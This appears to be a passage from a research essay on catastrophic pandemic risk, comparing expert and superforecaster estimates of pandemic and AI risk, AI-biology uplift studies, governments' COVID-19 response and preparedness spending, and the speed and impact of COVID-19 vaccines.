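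In the main event, participants debated a less severe scenario, in which a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. COVID-19 killed about a quarter of that share. Most teams started from the historical record, commonly settling on a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several noted that this rate would imply a 20–24% chance by 2100. The final medians for natural pathogens were lower, at 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts. The teams' written reasons for going lower included modern medicine, better surveillance, faster vaccine development and the lack of isolated populations like those that suffered many of the worst historical epidemics.

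Vaccine speed is one of the few lessons of COVID-19 that may have changed the estimates, in this case by lowering them. But participants also considered a century of medical progress, and there is no way to separate the two effects.

The biorisk experts' high risk estimates are harder to interpret alongside their forecasts of laboratory escapes and biological attacks. They expected 0.5 laboratory escapes killing more than 1,000 people by 2050, slightly fewer than the superforecasters' 0.68. Their median forecast for biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people was zero, compared with about 0.2 for the superforecasters, even though the experts considered extinction 100 times more likely. Williams suggests that respondents may have answered the questions without connecting them, or that the experts had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The longer horizon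 for extinction might also explain a little of the gap.

Hadshar also reports how participants would divide three resources among the risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and a hypothetical $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share on every question, except that superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war when dividing the $50 billion in the closing survey. Superforecasters otherwise put AI first even though they thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They presumably thought AI was more neglected, or cared more about extinction, and either view would favour AI in longtermists' comparisons of causes.

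### How the short-range forecasts turned out

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by 2025, and participants had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reading, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, while AI experts had assigned 24.6%.

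Superforecasters and experts also overestimated progress in some technologies. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper, and carbon capture from the air to be at least 30 times larger, by 2024 than they were. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. As individuals, neither did better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

The missed forecasts about AI are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI risk, but only a limited one. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can replace human labour, arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Superforecasters who had only misjudged the pace of AI would therefore still give much lower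 estimates than the experts, because most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do.

Accuracy scores are almost no help in judging forecasts about pathogens. Someone who gives a rare attack a 1% chance and someone who gives it a 0.01% chance score nearly the same if no attack happens. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their views on any of the long-range risks, so the scores are not a guide to whose estimates deserve more trust. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030.

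Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, left both sides' views on the long-range risks largely unchanged. They suspect that people look for confirming evidence when nobody will be able to check their forecasts for decades. If that is right, many people probably took COVID-19 as support for what they already believed about pandemics.

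### AI and human-caused epidemics

Forecasters were more willing to revise their estimates of biological risk when the reason was AI. In 2025, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. The same experts then considered 13 scenarios about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

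Most participants expected that to happen after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

The median forecast was a risk of 1.25% a year if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

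A separate model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a similar result for attackers working alone. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise by 12,000 a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million per epidemic, far fewer than COVID-19 caused.

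A later survey suggests that the experts' forecast did not rise to 1.5% after o3 passed the threshold. Months after that result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. They were not the same panel, so some of the difference may be chance. But the earlier panel may also have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

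Parry and colleagues then asked the same people again after a major piece of evidence arrived, which nobody did for COVID-19. The evidence was a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

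Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

That response is sensible because the evidence is weak. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so the result is compatible with AI making success 2.6 times more likely, or four times less likely. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and generally got further through the steps. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be more helpful. Novices may also be the wrong people to study, since most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about skilled attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist with AI assistance.

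COVID-19's disputed origin could affect these forecasts because the survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents. Someone certain that the virus escaped from a laboratory would count at least one such outbreak in recent decades. One such outbreak in 50 years is a rate of 2% a year, nearly seven times the median forecast. Most respondents either doubted a laboratory origin or gave past events little weight.

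### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The most recent panel focused on AI. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts and superforecasters gave forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They considered a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. In the rapid scenario, the median estimate for a catastrophe on that scale from any cause was 15%.

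The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each person attributed to AI. The median was about two thirds if progress is rapid and 30% if it is slow. Rapid progress would therefore leave about a third for all other risks, including pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters.

This does not mean that the experts thought pandemics had become safer. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, an attack with an AI-designed virus counts as an AI risk, so a growing danger from engineered pandemics would increase AI's share. Others regarded the dangers other than AI as large in their own right. The panel consisted of AI specialists, and pandemic researchers might divide the total differently.

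### Who answered

Critics of these surveys object most often to how the experts were chosen. The tournament recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Williams acknowledged that its biorisk experts were probably more worried about extinction than people at an ordinary global health conference would be. Their 1% estimate is therefore more likely to overstate the wider field's view than to understate it.

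The 2025 study recruited more broadly, including from leading molecular biology laboratories, and 78% of its experts had doctorates. But only 46 of the roughly 1,500 people invited (3%) finished the survey. Invitees were told it would take 5 to 15 hours. People willing to spend that long on AI and bioweapons may be unusually worried about them, or may just enjoy forecasting, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess.

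A 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats*, avoided some of this by approaching 25 highly experienced biosecurity specialists directly. Thirteen took part, seven of whom considered themselves highly knowledgeable about synthetic biological weapons. The participants were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens, but slightly more concerned about natural ones. This is some evidence against the longtermist view that nearly all the danger comes from technology, but the sample was small, and the survey measured general concern rather than the probability of extinction.

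A larger and more representative sample would give a more reliable median, but it would not make the respondents better informed. Virologists made the least accurate predictions of the laboratory trial, expecting 40% of novices with AI to succeed, so knowing the science does not guarantee good forecasts. In the same survey, the middle half of the answers on outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from.

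### COVID-19 or AI?

The table lists the main estimates with their thresholds and dates. "Specialists" are biorisk experts in the pathogen columns and AI experts in the AI column. The 2028 rows cannot be compared directly with the others because they give the risk in a single year of events thousands of times smaller than a global catastrophe.

| Asked in | Who answered | Event | Period | Engineered or human-caused pathogen | Natural pathogen | AI |
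|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Conference participants (Sandberg and Bostrom) | At least 1 billion dead | By 2100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 2008 | Conference participants (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Extinction | By 2100 | 2% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 2020 (written before COVID-19) | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 3.3% | 0.01% | 10% |
| About 2021 | Metaculus forecasters | At least 10% dead within 5 years | By 2100 | 4.18% | No figure | 3.99% |
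| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Over 10% dead within 5 years | By 2100 | 0.8% | 1% | 2.13% |
| 2022 | Tournament specialists | Over 10% dead within 5 years | By 2100 | 3% | 0.85% | 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.38% |
| 2022 | Tournament specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left | By 2100 | 1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 2023 | Metaculus forecasters | At least 10% dead within 5 years | By 2100 | 1.52% | 0.62% | 6.16% |
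| 2025 | 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Over 100,000 dead | 2028 only | 0.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2026 | 65 experts and superforecasters, after the laboratory trial | At least 100,000 dead or $1 trillion in damage | 2028 only | 0.2% | Not asked | Not asked |
| 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% dead within 5 years | By 2100 | Not asked | Not asked | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

Most pathogen estimates made after the pandemic are lower than the earlier ones. The biggest drop comes from adding superforecasters, who are more sceptical of extreme risks in general and were not part of the 2008 survey. Comparing each group's estimates for AI and engineered pathogens is one way to allow for differences in general pessimism. AI was rated 2.5 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction or existential catastrophe in the 2008 survey, and three times as likely both in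 Ord's book and among the tournament's specialists in 2022. Those specialists are the group most like the pre-pandemic estimators, and their estimates show no sign that COVID-19 changed the ranking. However, few biorisk experts answered, so the match could be a coincidence.

AI changed the estimates more than COVID-19 did. Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate for AI by half in about two years and cut their estimate for biotechnology by more than half. In the 2026 panel, the pace of AI progress alone changed the expected risk from AI fivefold. The evidence that AI changed estimates of biological risk is weaker. The experts in the 2025 study said that a more capable AI would raise their estimate fivefold, but the later group, questioned after such an AI existed, gave the same 0.3% as the original baseline and then lowered it. COVID-19 measurably changed only the expected frequency of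 similar pandemics.

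## How well did governments and health institutions respond, and did they prepare afterwards?

Before 2020, anyone estimating pandemic risk had to guess how well governments and health agencies would respond. COVID-19 replaced some of that guesswork with evidence. Most countries reacted late in the first months, a few did very well, and afterwards governments spent much less on preparing for the next pandemic than biosecurity specialists had expected.

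### January and February 2020

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the fullest chronology of the early weeks. Former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf led the review, which WHO's member states had requested.

News of the outbreak travelled quickly. On 30 December 2019, health authorities in Wuhan sent local hospitals urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia. WHO learned of the cluster the next day by three separate routes, and on 5 January it alerted every government. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and Thailand confirmed the first case outside China two days later. On 20 January, Chinese experts announced on television that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

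WHO did not declare a "public health emergency of international concern", its highest level of alert, until 30 January 2020, when there were 98 known cases outside China. The committee that advises on these declarations had met on 22 and 23 January but was split. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. It also thought WHO could have told countries to assume that a new respiratory virus spreads between people until the evidence showed otherwise.

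That lost about a week, and many governments then lost far more time by taking no concerted action until March. WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March, 41 days after the emergency declaration, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The panel called February "a lost month". It concluded that most governments had not grasped the threat or known how to respond, and that waiting seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the severity was uncertain. Since the 2009 influenza pandemic, at least 11 commissions had already produced 16 reports on preparedness, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

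### The American test

The United States found its first case on 20 January but had no widely usable test until the end of February. The government's auditors, the HHS Office of Inspector General, explain why in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The CDC gave the job of making the test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. The laboratory had never mass-produced a test and had no written procedures for doing so. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time.

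The CDC had no samples of the virus, so it needed synthetic viral material to check that its COVID-19 test worked. Under pressure to hurry, one of its laboratories made that material and the test's chemical ingredients at the same time, which it normally avoided because one could contaminate the other. The CDC shipped kits before finishing its quality checks. Within days, state and local laboratories reported that they could not get some kits to work. The CDC's own inquiry did not determine whether contamination or a process error caused the failures.

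According to Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies*, the US drug regulator had authorised no alternative to the CDC's test, so the country went weeks with few working tests. The regulator later loosened its rules, and many poor tests reached the market. The CDC produced a working kit within two months of seeing the genome, which was faster than it had managed for earlier diseases but too slow for this virus. The shortage of staff and procedures could have been fixed cheaply in advance.

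### Masks and the air

Official advice on masks changed several times. In late February 2020 the US Surgeon General urged people to stop buying them, partly to save supplies for health workers. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings in April, and WHO recommended masks for the public in June. In May 2021 the CDC told vaccinated Americans they could go without masks indoors, and in July it partly reversed this as the Delta variant spread. *How did we get here*, a history of research on droplets and aerosols, attributes the shifting guidance partly to confusion about how respiratory diseases spread.

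Large droplets fall to the ground near an infected person, so distance and handwashing help. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float for hours, and stopping them takes ventilation, filtration and close-fitting masks. WHO's director-general called the virus "airborne" at a press conference on 11 February 2020, then apologised for using "the military word". *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, a sociological study of the controversy, explains the remark by pointing to WHO's role in advising on biological weapons, where the routine is to treat an unknown respiratory pathogen as airborne until firm evidence shows that it isn't. For COVID-19, WHO did the opposite, and on 28 March it announced on Twitter that the virus was not airborne.

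*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes how slowly WHO and the CDC accepted that COVID-19 was airborne. WHO began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, accepted in April 2021 that aerosols mattered, and used the word "airborne" clearly on one web page that December. The CDC posted an acknowledgement of airborne transmission in September 2020, took it down three days later, and accepted it in May 2021. In the meantime, people spent money on disinfecting surfaces and putting up plastic screens, which do little against aerosols.

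The two best-known health agencies took more than a year to accept that COVID-19 was airborne. Jimenez and colleagues blame a belief that took hold around 1910, when public health officials fighting the old theory that "bad air" caused disease came to dismiss almost all airborne spread. They also suggest that the expense of better masks and ventilation discouraged agencies from recommending them. Several of the researchers had campaigned for the airborne view during the pandemic, so they are not neutral, but the dates of the agencies' statements are public record. The delay also matters for future pandemics because biosecurity specialists worry most about airborne pathogens.

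### The best and worst responses

The Independent Panel compared 28 countries with low, middling and high death rates up to March 2021. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried to stop transmission completely. They found cases early, traced contacts, and gave people somewhere to isolate and financial support while they did so. The countries with the worst results had uncoordinated policies, and their leaders played down the science. A country's wealth was a poor predictor of its death rate.

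Experience with earlier outbreaks helped countries respond to COVID-19. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed 774 people, the Asian countries hit hardest set up central health agencies and clear chains of command. Some African countries reused the systems they had built for Ebola.

The review ended before Delta caused large outbreaks in Vietnam and Thailand, and before China's deaths rose sharply when it abandoned its controls. Delay was still valuable because vaccines arrived in the meantime. According to Think Global Health's *COVID-19*, Belgium, Spain and the United Kingdom were among the ten countries with the highest death rates in 2020, but dropped well down the list after vaccinating. The United States had plenty of vaccine but kept losing more people than similar countries. CIDRAP's *US pandemic death toll higher than in 20 peer countries* reports that the gap in 2021 and early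 2022 was between 150,000 and 470,000 deaths.

### Did the preparedness rankings predict anything?

In October 2019, a few weeks before the outbreak, NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The World Economic Forum's *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020) reported that the United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

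The two countries' death tolls made the ranking look badly wrong. The GHS Index's reply, *The U.S. and COVID-19*, argued that ranking first had never meant being ready. That is fair, since NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) had reported an average score of 40.2 and said that no country was fully prepared. The Index had also given the United States zero for public confidence in government. But a ranking should at least put countries in roughly the right order, and the first studies found that this one did not. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million by July 2020.

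However, raw death counts are misleading for three reasons. Countries with good laboratories and registries record more of their deaths. Rich countries have higher scores but also older populations, and age was the main influence on who died. The virus also reached well-connected countries first. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the United Kingdom, high-scoring countries had more deaths early on but fewer by July 2021.

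Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with the first two problems together. They used estimates of excess deaths in place of reported ones, and compared them with the number each country would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

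A country with a ratio of 2 lost twice as many people as its age structure would predict from American death rates.

| Study | Countries | Measure of deaths | Correlation with Index score (negative means higher scores went with fewer deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* | Worldwide | Reported deaths per million, to July 2020 | +0.31 |
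| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and UK | Reported deaths per person, early in the pandemic | +0.52 |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and UK | Reported deaths per person, to July 2021 | −0.55 |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | +0.11 (may be chance) |
| Ledesma and colleagues | 183 | Excess deaths adjusted for age, 2020–2021 | −0.39 |

After also allowing for national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that countries scoring 20 points higher on the Index had mortality ratios about 0.8 lower (the world average was 1.8). This is a large difference, but it disappeared when they used WHO's or *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths. Some of the researchers work for NTI, which co-produces the Index.

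*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 59 countries with complete monthly records, higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But among rich countries and among emerging economies, taken separately, the link was mostly too weak to distinguish from chance. Splitting a small sample makes any link harder to detect, but the scores may largely have reflected how developed a country was.

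In Ledesma and colleagues' data, the general effectiveness of government had the strongest correlation with fewer deaths (−0.60). The correlations for emergency response operations (−0.03) and practising response plans (−0.12) were not distinguishable from zero. The claim that preparedness made things worse was therefore a statistical mistake. Preparedness plausibly helped, but this is unproven. If competent government was the main reason for fewer deaths, a funder who pays for plans and exercises in a badly run country may achieve little.

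The United States remains an exception, on any measure, to the link between preparedness and fewer COVID deaths. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* notes that 62 countries had lower age-adjusted death ratios than the United States, which ranked first for preparedness. *Why Did the Best Prepared Country in the World Fare So Poorly* (Nuzzo and Ledesma, 2023) treats it as an outlier from a general rule that preparedness helps. The exception matters to anyone worried about global catastrophes because so much of the world's biosecurity money and expertise was American.

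### The spending that hardly came

Ord said in 2024 that he had a very high opinion of WHO and the CDC before the pandemic, and that they did not live up to it. He had also expected people to unite against an obvious common danger. They did at first, but within months the response had split along existing political and national lines. He concluded that such unity does not last long and that anyone hoping to use it must act quickly.

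Ord was also surprised by how little new money went to preparing for future pandemics. Biosecurity specialists talk about a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments overspend after a disaster and then lose interest. Many expected a large increase in funding after COVID-19, and planned to direct it towards a wide range of threats and protect it from later cuts. Ord thought that even the panic stage never came, because new spending was weak in the United Kingdom and weaker in the United States.

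The American record supports him. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in its domestic spending package, Build Back Better. That September the White House also published a plan for about $65 billion over seven to ten years, covering vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning. That is around 0.3% of the $22 trillion in lost output that the Independent Panel expected the pandemic to cost the world by 2025. Congress never funded the full plan. Negotiators dropped the $30 billion as the package shrank, and what remained of the package became law in August 2022 as the Inflation Reduction Act. Advocates for preparedness got the money proposed but lacked the influence to defend it against competing demands, and few voters were asking for it.

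Governments were willing to spend on the emergency itself. By November 2020, one US agency alone had put $14 billion into COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. Congress also approved smaller sums for preparedness, and in December 2022 it created a permanent White House office for pandemic policy. The British government published a biological security strategy in 2023 and put its spending in the area at about £1.5 billion a year. But by mid-2025, the second Trump administration had left the White House office almost empty and had asked Congress to cut the CDC's budget roughly in half.

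### The treaty and WHO

The main international result is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025. It is not yet in force. Countries still have to agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from studying them, and Reuters' *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* (2026) reports that the treaty cannot take effect without it.

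The dispute is over what countries should get in return for sharing pathogen samples and genetic sequences. Vaccine makers need these quickly, wherever an outbreak starts, and poorer countries, which had to wait for vaccines in 2021, want a guaranteed share of vaccines in exchange. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries insisted on binding contracts, signed as soon as anyone gets access to a pathogen. The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and were given another year. In November, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began. National ratifications would come after that.

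The United States will probably not be among them. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. WHO lost its largest donor, and the United States gave up its vote in the body that runs the international alert system for disease outbreaks.

One reform took effect in September 2025, when amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules that govern WHO's alerts, added a higher level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The change addresses a real problem, since many governments in early 2020 had not understood that WHO had already issued its highest alert. It does not address the problem of governments that understand an alert but delay acting on it.

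### What lasted, and what the public remembers

Some of what people built during the pandemic is still in use. The CDC set up a national system that tests sewage for the virus and can show infections rising before sick people come forward. Human Journey's *What Happened in the USA During the Pandemic* describes it as a continuing early-warning system. Vaccine technology is the largest lasting gain. Researchers also know much more about how respiratory viruses spread indoors, and Ord considers cleaner indoor air one of the most promising defences because it works against unknown pathogens and requires little of the public.

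The share of Americans who called the coronavirus a major threat to the population's health fell from about two thirds in mid-2020 to about a fifth by early 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Much of that fall is reasonable, since the disease had become far less deadly and the question was about COVID-19, not the next pandemic. In the 2025 survey, 72% also said that the pandemic had done more to drive the country apart than to bring it together. A politician who campaigns on pandemic preparedness therefore has to raise a subject that most voters associate with division.

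### How the record bears on catastrophic biorisk

Governments might act faster against a much deadlier disease because it would frighten people more, and this is the best reason to doubt that February 2020 shows how they would respond to a catastrophe. But governments waited partly because they did not know how bad the virus was, and the fatality rate of any new pathogen will be uncertain in its first weeks. Containment also depends on when people become infectious. Health workers could contain SARS because people became infectious only some days after falling ill, whereas COVID-19 spread before people felt sick. Someone designing a pathogen to cause a pandemic would prefer one that spreads before symptoms appear.

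The poor record of governments and health institutions is a good reason to raise estimates of the risk that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, but a weaker reason to raise estimates of extinction risk. Whether that many people die depends on how most countries respond, and most responded badly to COVID-19, whereas a few well-defended countries could be enough to prevent extinction.

The response to COVID-19 is also evidence about warning shots, meaning harmful events that could move people to prevent something worse. Ord had counted on people responding to such events when he halved his estimate of total existential risk. COVID-19 killed about 20 million people and led to a stalled treaty, a slightly better alert system and a small fraction of the money the White House had requested. SARS killed fewer than a thousand, yet it led several Asian governments to rebuild their defences against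 outbreaks. Disasters can evidently prompt preparation, but the death toll does not determine how much.

Preparation for the worst pandemics is still neglected, so an extra dollar from a donor should achieve more than it would have if governments had increased funding as much as expected. But grants meant to persuade governments to spend more now look less likely to succeed than they did in 2019. The case for donating has held up better for work that donors can fund directly, such as developing better masks or testing ways to clean indoor air.

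## Does the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines show that pandemics can be defended against?

Vaccines exceeded expectations more than any other part of the COVID-19 response. Britain authorised the first fully tested one less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. If medicine can now keep up with new diseases, pandemics are more tractable than they seemed in 2019, which would strengthen the case for prioritising biosecurity relative to AI risk.

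### From genome to a billion doses

Most of the dates below come from the Center for Health Security's *COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timeline* (2023). The dates of Moderna's design and first batch come from the fact-checking site Gigafact, and the date of the efficacy result comes from Wellcome's *A year of Covid-19*.

| Date | Event | Days since genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome | 0 |
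| 13 January 2020 | Moderna finalises its vaccine design | 2 |
| 7 February 2020 | Moderna completes its first batch for human trials | 27 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech start their large efficacy trial | 198 |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech report more than 90% efficacy | 303 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
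| 31 January 2021 | 100 million doses given worldwide | 386 |
| 24 April 2021 | 1 billion doses given worldwide | 469 |

Moderna had a vaccine ready for testing by day 27, and it later proved 94.5% effective. US regulators authorised it on day 342, so more than nine tenths of the time went on testing and approval. Supply took even longer, since a billion doses would give two each to only about 6% of humanity.

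Ord puts the previous record for developing a vaccine at ten years, but the record usually cited is the mumps vaccine, which took less than five. Maurice Hilleman, a microbiologist at the drug company Merck, swabbed his sick daughter's throat in 1963, and the United States licensed a vaccine made from her virus at the end of 1967. Counting from 1963 understates the development time, because researchers had been growing mumps virus since the 1940s. Influenza vaccines for new strains take about six months, but they update a product that regulators already know. The COVID-19 vaccines therefore cut the record for a new disease roughly fivefold, about half the improvement that Ord's figure implies.

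Ord also recalls an expert consensus in early 2020 that a vaccine would take at least a couple of years. Some experts were more hopeful, including Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute and said in March that a vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in May an analyst at the data firm GlobalData still called a launch before the end of the year "very optimistic", partly because no mRNA vaccine had yet been proven to work in people. The vaccines arrived sooner than all of these forecasts, and a few months sooner than Fauci's.

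### What saved the time

Earlier coronavirus research gave scientists a head start. Coronaviruses use a spike protein to enter cells. The spike changes shape as the virus enters, and the antibodies that best block infection recognise its original shape. Researchers working on MERS, a deadlier coronavirus discovered in 2012, had found a way to lock the spike in that shape. According to NIH, the US government's medical research agency, scientists adapted the method for the new virus in early 2020.

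The mRNA technology used by Moderna and BioNTech also helped. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the spike, so the manufacturer needs only the virus's sequence. Older methods require growing and weakening a pathogen, or producing its proteins. But mRNA was less essential than people often assume. Oxford University and AstraZeneca put the spike gene into a harmless virus, and Britain authorised their vaccine four weeks after Pfizer's. The Chinese company Sinopharm used killed virus, a method more than a century old, and began its large efficacy trial nine days before Pfizer.

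Developers then merged stages of testing that they would normally run one after another. Oxford and AstraZeneca began a combined first- and second-stage trial on 23 April 2020 and a combined second- and third-stage trial five weeks later. The main extra risk was losing the money spent on later trials if an earlier one failed.

Governments and companies took the same gamble on manufacturing. A month after the first volunteer received a dose, the US agency BARDA, which funds medical defences against emergencies, awarded Moderna up to $483 million, according to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. Pfizer spent $500 million on production equipment, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2021* (2021). Factories could therefore start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

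Widespread infection made the vaccine trials faster. An efficacy trial produces a result once enough participants have caught the disease. Pfizer enrolled about 43,000 people, gave half of them a placebo, and reached its final result after 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Because the groups were the same size, the efficacy was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. In 2015, large Ebola vaccine trials in Liberia and Sierra Leone could not measure efficacy because the epidemic was ending.

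Governments can pay for merged trials and early manufacturing against any pathogen, but they can't produce years of earlier research on demand. The next virus may also be harder to vaccinate against. Nearly everyone who caught COVID-19 recovered, which was early evidence that the immune system could defeat the virus. HIV, by contrast, mutates quickly and almost nobody clears it naturally, and there is still no vaccine after four decades of work.

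### How many lives the vaccines saved

The two best-known estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ almost eightfold. One comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to the deaths in each of 185 countries, then reran it without vaccines and counted the extra deaths. They estimated that vaccines saved 14.4 million lives in the first year of vaccination when they fitted the model to reported deaths, and 19.8 million when they fitted it to excess deaths.

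Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *JAMA Health Forum*, estimated only 2.5 million lives saved by late 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. They used a simpler calculation for each age group:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share later infected × infection fatality rate × vaccine's protection against death

About 90% of the lives saved were those of people aged 60 or over, and the vaccines prevented one death for every 5,400 doses.

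The methods err in opposite directions. The simpler calculation counts only the protection of vaccinated people, so it leaves out deaths that vaccines prevented by slowing transmission or keeping hospitals from overflowing. Its result also depends on fatality rates, and John Ioannidis had argued since early 2020 that others were overestimating them. The *Lancet* model includes the effects on transmission, but it assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many would have kept their distance for longer as deaths rose.

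The higher estimate, 19.8 million lives saved, implies about 31 million deaths in one year without vaccines. At the median country's fatality rate in January 2021 (0.31%), that many deaths would have required 10 billion infections, more than the number of people alive. Even at the Alpha variant's higher fatality rate, they would have required nearly 6 billion. Overflowing hospitals would have raised the death rate, so the estimate is possible, but it is probably too high. Even the lowest estimate is more than a million lives saved, which makes the vaccines one of the most successful parts of the response.

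### A vaccine in 100 days

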